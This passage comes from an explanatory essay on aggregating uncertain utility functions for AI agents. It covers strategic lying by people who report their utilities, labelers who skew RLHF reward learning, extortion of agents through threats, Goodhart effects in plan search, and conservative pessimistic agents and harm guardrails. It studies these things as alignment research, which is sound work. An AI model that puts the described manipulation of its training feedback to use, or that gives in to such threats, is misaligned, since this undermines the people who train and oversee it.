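This lie can backfire if the agent also faces risks. Suppose a new option F carries a 10% chance of D and otherwise leads to something worth 9 to Ann and 6 to Ben. Its true expected value to Ann is −0.9, but under her false report it is 8.3. After range normalization, F scores 0.79 and beats B, so Ann, who hid the catastrophe to get B instead of C, now faces a 10% chance of it. If she had been honest, F would have scored 0.89 and lost to C, which scores 0.92.

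### When is honesty the best report?

The voting argument for variance normalization can be extended to false reports. Suppose the agent maximizes the sum, and Ann knows nothing about the other reports, so every pair of options seems equally likely to be a close call. If her true utilities are u and she reports v, her chance of tipping the choice from y to x depends on the reported gap, v(x) − v(y), but her gain is the true gap, u(x) − u(y). Adding up over all pairs of the n options gives

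Σ (u(x) − u(y))(v(x) − v(y)) = n² σ_u σ_v ρ,

where σ_u and σ_v are the standard deviations of u and v, and ρ is the correlation between them. Variance normalization sets σ_v to 1, so Ann can affect only ρ. An honest report makes ρ equal to 1, the highest possible value.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with showing that variance normalization resists lying if a utility function is chosen without knowledge of what the others will be. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which he later wrote with MacAskill and Ord, instead argues for variance normalization on the basis of equal say.

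With range normalization, the same calculation shows that Ann does best with an extreme report, giving 1 to every option above her average and 0 to every option below it. This turns the method into *approval voting*, in which voters mark each option as acceptable or not. With D on the list, Ann's average is −18, so she would give A, B and C a 1, and the agent would learn nothing about how she ranks them.

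Ann's lie about D is consistent with the result for variance, because she knows that nobody will choose D. Only the gaps among A, B and C matter to her, and the lie makes those gaps 12.6 times as large after normalization. If she knew nothing about the other reports, the lie would be a mistake, because its correlation with her true utilities is only 0.58.

The argument for honesty therefore depends on what people believe about each other. The probabilities used to calculate the variance must match each person's beliefs about which options are in contention. If people's beliefs differ, no single measure of variance can match all of them.

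In real elections, voters usually have some idea of who can win. Suppose half the voters value A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, the other half value them at 1, 2 and 0, and everyone assumes that C can't win. With variance normalization, a voter gets the widest gap between A and B by putting C halfway between them. If everyone does this, all three options tie, although every voter likes C least. With range normalization, voters can give their favourite 1 and both other options 0, and C loses. Voters have more reason to exaggerate under range normalization, but it gives a better result here.

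### The same test with a minimum

The argument for honesty assumes that the agent adds the reports together. To see whether anything similar holds for a minimum, suppose the options are A, B and C, and Ann knows that the other person values them at 6, 3 and 1 in some order, with all six orders equally likely. Ann considers reporting B as 4.5 instead of 6. The table gives her average true utility over the six cases after variance normalization, with both means set to 0.

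| Rule | Honest report | B reported as 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8.67 | 8.00 |
| Minimum | 8.00 | 8.67 |

The lie leaves Ann 0.67 worse off under the sum and 0.67 better off under the minimum. It helps her when the other person values A at 3 and B at 6. If she reports honestly, B scores 0 and A scores −0.16, so the agent chooses B. If she lies, B scores −0.30 and the agent chooses A.

Under a minimum, Ann can lower an option's score by reporting a low value, but she can't raise it above the value the other person gives it. She therefore gains most by reporting low values for her favourite's rivals. Variance normalization limits how far she can lower their scores. When Ben reports the original 1, 4 and 6, A scores −1.30, so for A to win, Ann would have to push both B and C below that. But with three options, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, two values can't both be below −0.71. Neither Ann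 nor Ben can get their favourite by lying in this case, but that depends on these particular numbers.

Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining, which applies a minimum to range-normalized gains and allows lotteries, also rewards lying. In the running example, honest reports give A with probability 1/11 and B otherwise, which is worth 6.36 to Ann on average. If she reports B as 5.3, the probability of A rises to 16% and her average rises to 6.63. But if she reports B below 5.2, B no longer looks like a good compromise, and the solution becomes an even lottery between A and C, which is worth 6 to her.

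The same solution rewards people for hiding their dislike of risk. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing £100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Ben's utility is proportional to the money he receives, and Ann's is proportional to the square root of hers. If s is the fraction Ann receives, the solution sets √s equal to 1 − s, which gives her about £38. If she claims to have the same utility function as Ben, she gets £50.

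### What a rule immune to lying has to give up

A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by a false report, whatever the others say. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a rule that chooses among at least three options without using chance, and under which every option can win, is strategy-proof only if one person dictates the choice.

Lotteries add only a little freedom. In 1980, Aanund Hylland studied rules that take people's full utility functions and return a lottery over the options. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, gave a new proof of his theorem. The only strategy-proof rule of this kind that also meets a weak unanimity condition is *random dictatorship*, which draws one person with fixed probabilities and takes that person's favourite option. (A reader found a gap in the new proof, which Dutta and colleagues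 repaired in 2008.)

Random dictatorship is strategy-proof because Ann's report matters only if she is drawn, and then an honest report gets her what she wants most. But the rule also ignores compromises such as B. An even chance of A or C is no better for Ann on average than B, and it is worse for Ben. Whichever of them is drawn, the agent picks the other's worst option, the outcome a cautious agent uses a minimum to avoid.

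Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2014), in *Continuous Cardinal Incentive Compatible Mechanisms are Ordinal*, show that the loss of information is more general. Any voting mechanism that gives people no reason to lie, and meets a mild continuity condition, can use only their rankings. It would have to treat Ann's 10, 6 and 2 the same as 10, 3 and 2, although normalization preserves the value of B relative to A and C. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that, as a result, people can sometimes gain by lying under any normalization that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator.

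### Labelers with an agenda

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labelers compare a model's answers, and a labeler may want to push the model towards particular views. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a system that learns a separate reward function from each labeler. They prove that MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of whoever does worst, isn't strategy-proof. The same is true of a method that maximizes average reward using pessimistic estimates.

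With the averaging method, one liar can ruin the result. In the paper's example, one labeler strongly disagrees with all the others and claims to care greatly about a feature that matters to nobody. By exaggerating, that labeler can make the system choose a policy with an average reward near zero, even though a very good policy is available and the system has plenty of data.

Strategy-proofness can greatly reduce the average reward here too. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the training problem as a vote and apply the theorem on dictators, which implies that a strategy-proof method must either follow one fixed labeler or always choose between the same two actions. With k labelers, there are cases in which such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it has.

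They get around this by also assuming that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates each labeler's weights on the features and takes the median weight for each feature. If three labelers give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2. The third labeler can't raise it by claiming 900, and the first can't lower it by claiming −900. The method then takes a minimum over the statistical uncertainty in these medians.

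The result is only approximately strategy-proof, because a labeler can still exploit errors in the estimates. With enough comparisons, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler. This requires each labeler's comparisons to cover all the policies the system might choose, not just the good ones. The bound on the loss in average reward shrinks as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow, if comparisons grow fast enough relative to labelers.

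A median resists lies because it ignores how extreme a report is, whereas a minimum depends entirely on the lowest report. If one labeler in ten knows that a feature is dangerous and the other nine mildly like it, the warning affects the median no more than a slight dislike would. Replacing the minimum with a median makes it harder to gain by lying but removes much of the protection that a single well-informed candidate could provide.

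Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find more strategy-proof rules by assuming that every question put to the model has two possible answers and that people's utilities are weighted sums of known features. The system can then settle each question by a vote that counts only which answer each person prefers, so exaggerating doesn't help. Random dictatorship is a special case, and a single model can imitate it on average by answering at random with suitable probabilities. The theorems that leave random dictatorship as the only strategy-proof rule allow a wider range of preferences.

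The votes don't measure how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare, for example when most people slightly prefer one answer and a few would suffer greatly from it. On four sets of real judgements, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, the loss was limited because people's preferences didn't follow that pattern. Even so, some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data did worse under random dictatorship than they would have if the model had picked answers at random.

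The designer also keeps considerable power. Random dictatorship is strategy-proof only if the designer sets each person's probability of being chosen without looking at the reports. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe systems that guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare, with the minimum rule as a special case. They acknowledge that such choices concentrate power in whoever makes them, and leave open who that should be.

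### Threats and temptations

Option D supports Stuart Armstrong's suspicion that range normalization invites extortion because it counts the worst outcome. An outsider who wants the agent to choose C instead of B only has to give it a way to bring about D, and never has to carry anything out. Under regret normalization, an outsider who wants A can instead offer a temptation, an option that is very good under u1 and very bad under u2.

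In bargaining, the zero of the scale is what happens if the parties fail to agree, and threats can change that directly. Suppose Ann and Ben both value money in proportion and would normally divide £100 equally. Now Ann becomes able to destroy £50 of Ben's savings if they don't agree. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution measures Ben's gain from this lower starting point, so any agreement seems to benefit him more than before. It sets

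x/100 = (150 − x)/150,

where x is Ann's share in pounds, and gives her £60. Range normalization does the same to a candidate whose worst option becomes worse, as it did to u1 when D was added.

Fixing the normalization set beforehand stops new options from changing the scale, but it doesn't stop an outsider from threatening to make the existing options worse. Suppose the agent has 99% credence in u1 and 1% in u2, and an outsider threatens to lower A and B to −90 under u2, without changing their values under u1, unless the agent chooses C. On the original numbers, A still has the highest weighted sum, at 9.0 against 2.0 for C. An agent using the minimum rule gives in and chooses C, because a low enough value under one candidate sets an option's minimum, however unlikely that candidate is.

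Normalizing by range over the three options once the threat has been made would weaken it. A and B get 0 under u2, however bad the outsider makes them, and C gets 0 under u1, so all three options have a minimum of 0 and tie. The agent no longer gives in automatically, but it would respond the same way if the −90 were a real danger that nobody had threatened.

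## Would averaging the candidates avoid the problem?

The threat against A and B would not have worked against a weighted sum, and a weighted sum also needs no common zero. These are two reasons to average the candidates instead of taking a minimum. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a designer who prefers a minimum must have some reason to expect the average to go wrong. She can then work out how bad that problem is and what she would give up to avoid it, include the answer in the utility functions, and average them.

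### Three kinds of variable

Armstrong imagines an agent that has a list of variables that might matter but doesn't know which ones do. *Valuable* variables add value in proportion to their amount. *Necessary* variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, must stay above 0, or the valuable ones count for nothing. *Disastrous* variables, such as a measure of wellbeing that turns negative when people suffer, cost exp(−v) at level v, which grows very quickly below 0. The agent knows that n of the N variables of each kind matter (n and N can differ between kinds). Each possible selection gives one candidate,

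u = (sum of selected valuable variables) × (1 if every selected necessary variable is above 0, otherwise 0) − (sum of exp(−v) over selected disastrous variables),

and all the candidates are equally likely.

| Kind of variable | Weighted average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable | counts each one at n/N of its amount | counts only the n lowest |
| Necessary, with one below 0 | multiplies the valuable part by 1 − n/N | multiplies the valuable part by 0 |
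| Disastrous | charges (n/N)·exp(−v) for each one | charges exp(−v) for each of the n lowest |

Suppose there are ten variables of each kind, and one of each kind matters. Raising nine valuable variables to 100 and leaving the tenth at 0 gives an average of 90 but a minimum of 0, so the minimum rule ranks it below raising all ten to 1. Armstrong thinks the average is clearly better here, because these variables are by definition ones we can trade off against each other.

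The two rules are nearly equivalent for disastrous variables. At a level of −5, the penalty is 148 under the minimum and 14.8 under the average. Because the penalty is exponential, dividing it by 10 has the same effect as raising the variable by log 10, or 2.3, so the average penalizes −5 as much as the minimum penalizes −2.7. An agent that averages therefore still tries hard to avoid disasters.

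The rules differ most on necessary variables. The minimum treats every one as essential, even if only one in a trillion trillion of them matters. In one of Armstrong's cases, a necessary variable is already negative. Suppose the valuable variables add up to 1,000,000, and a gamble would reduce them to 0.001 in exchange for a one-in-a-billion chance of raising the negative variable above 0. Candidates that count this variable as necessary give 0 to doing nothing and 10⁻¹² to the gamble. The minimum rule therefore chooses the gamble, which almost certainly loses nearly all the value and gains nothing. If one necessary variable in a thousand matters, averaging favors doing nothing, which scores 999,000 compared with about 0.001 for the gamble.

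This failure depends on where we set the zero. If we give doing nothing the value 0 under every candidate, the gamble scores almost −1,000,000, so the agent does nothing. Minimax regret also chooses doing nothing, and range normalization produces a tie. But Armstrong's zero represents the same loss under every candidate, so it isn't an arbitrary offset. A designer who moves it to avoid the failure has to give up the idea that the rule protects whichever candidate describes the worst situation.

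### Building caution into the average

When outcomes are certain, the soft-minimum already ranks options as a weighted average of −exp(−β u_i(x)) would. A designer who likes the soft-minimum because it penalizes large losses heavily could transform each candidate in this way and then average. (With lotteries, the results can differ, because the transformation also makes each candidate averse to risk.)

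However, this average depends on the offsets again, since adding a constant to a candidate before the transformation acts like changing its credence. Offsets are irrelevant in a plain average only because a loss of 1 counts the same at every level. Once the designer makes losses matter more below some level, she has to specify that level for each candidate.

In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), Armstrong builds in caution differently. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spread over 1,005 variables. It knows five that people care about. People also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which. Some of those 1,000 are "stiff", meaning that raising them takes 40 times as much of the budget. If utility is the mean of the 105 variables that matter, the agent leaves the stiff ones barely above 0. Armstrong instead has the agent maximize the expected value of the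 lowest of the 105, to reflect the idea that losing one thing people care about can ruin the rest. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that people care about at least one is about 99%, so the agent has to look after all 1,005.

This agent averages over candidates, but each candidate contains a minimum over variables. In the example, the variables all start at 0 and share a scale. If they were friendship and clean air, the designer would have to decide how much friendship is equivalent to a given amount of clean air. The designer would then have moved the normalization problem from the candidates to the variables without solving it.

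Armstrong acknowledges that listing the variables is a challenge, and that an agent might not know whether people want a variable to be high or low. He also admits in the later post that he compared a carefully built average with a crude minimum. A designer could build the functions in the minimum with equal care, but he thinks the work would then look much like building a good average. He says the argument is not fully proven.

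### When the designer doesn't trust the weights

Averaging requires roughly correct weights, and people may be bad at supplying them. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, describes a robot that loses 1 point for each turn it takes to reach a flag and 10 for crushing an object people value. The designers first estimate that people value one object in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, but the right answer is one in three. Suppose going around an object takes two extra turns, and so loses 2 points. An agent that averages crushes the object when the estimate is one in six, because the expected loss is only 1.7, but goes around it when the estimate is one in three, because the expected loss is 3.3. An agent that uses the minimum goes around it whatever the estimate.

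Armstrong's solution is for the robot to notice that the designers keep revising their estimate upwards and to move straight to one in three. That works for a quantity somebody has thought of estimating, but he concedes that the robot also has to allow for kinds of uncertainty nobody has thought of. He also grants that taking a minimum may be safer in practice if people are too clever when they try to write down all their preferences.

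Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, raises a further objection that applies even if the true utility function is on the list. A candidate's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the resources. An agent with half its credence on a utility function that counts paperclips and half on one that counts staples may make only the item that takes fewer resources. Demski concludes that the true candidate needs a weight above 1/2 to guarantee that the agent gives it any consideration.

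The threshold follows from a short calculation if every candidate's values run from 0 to 1. Let the true candidate have weight w. Its favourite option has an average of at least w, so the chosen option must do at least as well. If the chosen option is worth u to the true candidate, its average is at most wu + (1 − w), which gives

u ≥ (2w − 1)/w.

At w = 0.6, the true candidate gets at least a third of its best value, and at w = 0.5 it may get nothing. But if the other candidates' values run from 0 to 1,000, the threshold for w rises from 0.5 to about 0.999, so Demski's guarantee also needs a normalization.

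In a comment, Armstrong replies that the threshold is right only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If the true utility falls steeply when something essential is lost, maximizing the average will usually protect it. Demski agrees that such assumptions could help, and adds that candidates learned from the same data should agree about a lot. However, they agree least on unfamiliar plans. In the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski worries that a powerful search will find strange plans that score extremely high under most candidates, and that these scores will outweigh the very low scores from the few others.

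Under a minimum, the other candidates can't outvote the one that gives a plan its lowest score. One commenter notes that the true preferences don't need to be on the list, as long as some candidate rules out every plan they would rule out. For an average to reject such a plan, that candidate would also need enough weight and would have to give the plan a low enough value.

### Cases where a worst case has a guarantee

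Armstrong accepts that there may be theorems limiting how badly a minimum can go wrong, but says we could use them to design a better average. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter prove such a theorem for an agent that is unsure how the world works. The agent collects its most probable models of the world until they cover a chosen share of its belief, then maximizes the lowest expected reward among them. If the share is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, even one the designers didn't describe, unless a human mentor chooses the action.

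To prove this, Cohen and Hutter pair the true model with a pessimistic copy that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and predicts zero reward forever after. No evidence from before the event can count against the copy. As long as the copy is in the agent's set, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0, the lowest possible, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

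To rule out a new action, an average may need an extreme penalty for the bad outcome. If the copy has a credence of 1 in 1,000, and the new action is worth 0.9 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, its average is 0.899. A familiar action is worth 0.8, so the agent takes the new one. To prevent this, the designer would have to value the bad outcome below about −99, on a scale that originally ran from 0 to 1. This is a trade-off in Armstrong's sense, but the designer would have to state it for events she hasn't thought of.

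The minimum doesn't remove the need for weights either. If the agent initially gives the copy a credence of 1 in 1,000, it must consider models covering 99.999% of its belief to get a 99% guarantee. The guarantee also depends on all the models' rewards sharing the same zero point. If we could add 1 to the copy's rewards alone, the copy would no longer supply the worst case.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to probabilities of harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging their predictions fails if the correct member is in the minority, but the highest predicted probability of harm is never below the correct one. The predictions don't need to be normalized before taking the highest, because a 30% chance of harm means the same thing to every member.

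One experiment used a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much. A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated risk was above a threshold. With a strict threshold, averaging over theories prevented all explosions, but with looser thresholds the machine often exploded. Using the most cautious plausible theory caused few explosions when the plausibility test let in many theories, but it blocked almost every arm and earned little. With a moderate test, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. So even without a scale problem, taking the minimum gives protection mainly by giving up reward.

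A comment on Armstrong's post gives an example in which an agent should plan for the worst case. An opponent hides landmines on the routes a vehicle might take, and the agent can't predict where. Since the opponent will choose the worst places, the agent should plan for them, perhaps by picking its route at random. Although nobody chooses the true utility function to hurt the agent, a search over many plans tends to select those that a mistaken candidate overrates, which can have a similar effect.

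### The effect of an unknown scale

Demski mentions a weighted version of the product rule, which raises each candidate's value to the power of that candidate's weight before multiplying. An option worth 0 under any candidate scores 0 overall, so gains under the other candidates can't make up for it.

We can compare this rule with the average and the minimum by dividing 100 units of metal between paperclips and staples. Each candidate has a credence of 1/2, and its utility is the square root of the amount of metal allocated to its product. The table shows the share that goes to staples.

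| Rule | Original utilities | Staple utility × 10 | Staple utility + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Minimum | 50% | 1% | 17% |
| Product | 50% | 50% | 35% |

Stretching a candidate gives it more influence under the average and less under the minimum. Stretching doesn't affect the product's choice, but changing the offset can, and the product gives unlikely candidates only weak protection. In the example with A, B and C, the product chooses A when u2 has a credence of 1%, and would do so until A's value under u2 fell from 1 to about 10⁻²¹.

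Diminishing returns partly protect the average, which with linear utilities would give everything to staples after the multiplication, but they don't protect it from a candidate with enormous stakes. In the next table, doing nothing is worth 0 under every candidate, and one candidate with a credence of 0.1% differs from the rest on a new option.

| Unlikely candidate | All the others | Average | Minimum |
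|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | −5 | 995, accept | −5, refuse |
| −1,000,000 | 5 | −995, refuse | −1,000,000, refuse |
| −100 | 5 | 4.9, accept | −100, refuse |

A huge positive value can dominate the average but not the minimum, because the other candidates cap the score, while a huge negative value can dominate both. The minimum therefore protects against candidates that overrate a plan but not against those that underrate it, and the last row shows that an underestimate doesn't have to be large to determine the minimum. This is a good tradeoff if the main danger is a search that finds overrated plans. If mistaken candidates are as likely to underrate plans as overrate them, the agent may refuse almost everything.

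Distrusting the weights doesn't by itself justify taking a minimum when the scales are also unknown, because the minimum still depends on the scales and offsets, even though it doesn't use the weights.

### Does normalizing for a minimum supply the trade-offs?

Once the agent has normalized its candidates, it needs only weights to average them. In the example with A, B and C, range normalization sets an exchange rate by making 8 units of u1 equal to 5 units of u2. An agent that uses this rate when it takes a minimum can't also claim that it has no exchange rate for an average.

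A theorem from social choice suggests that we can't choose between the two rules from the numbers alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that if both levels and units of utility are comparable between people, any rule that meets a short list of conditions must either be leximin or agree with the sum except perhaps when totals are tied. The conditions include treating people alike and not always letting the best-off person have their way. Treating candidates alike would mean giving them equal weight.

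Still, a designer may trust one part of a normalization, such as the zero points, more than another, such as the exchange rate. If we set each candidate's worst option to 0 in the running example, u1 becomes 8, 4 and 0, and u2 becomes 0, 3 and 5. The minimum rule then chooses B whatever positive factor we multiply u2 by, while the sum, as before, chooses B only for factors between 4/3 and 2. The minimum rule's choice here depends on getting the zeros right, but not on the exchange rate.

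The same thing happens if the designer knows each candidate's threshold for acceptability but has only guessed the units. If she sets each candidate's zero at its threshold, the minimum rejects any option that falls below a threshold, provided that some option is above them all. An average would rely on her guessed units to weigh gains under one candidate against losses under another, so a large enough gain under one could outweigh an unacceptable outcome under another.
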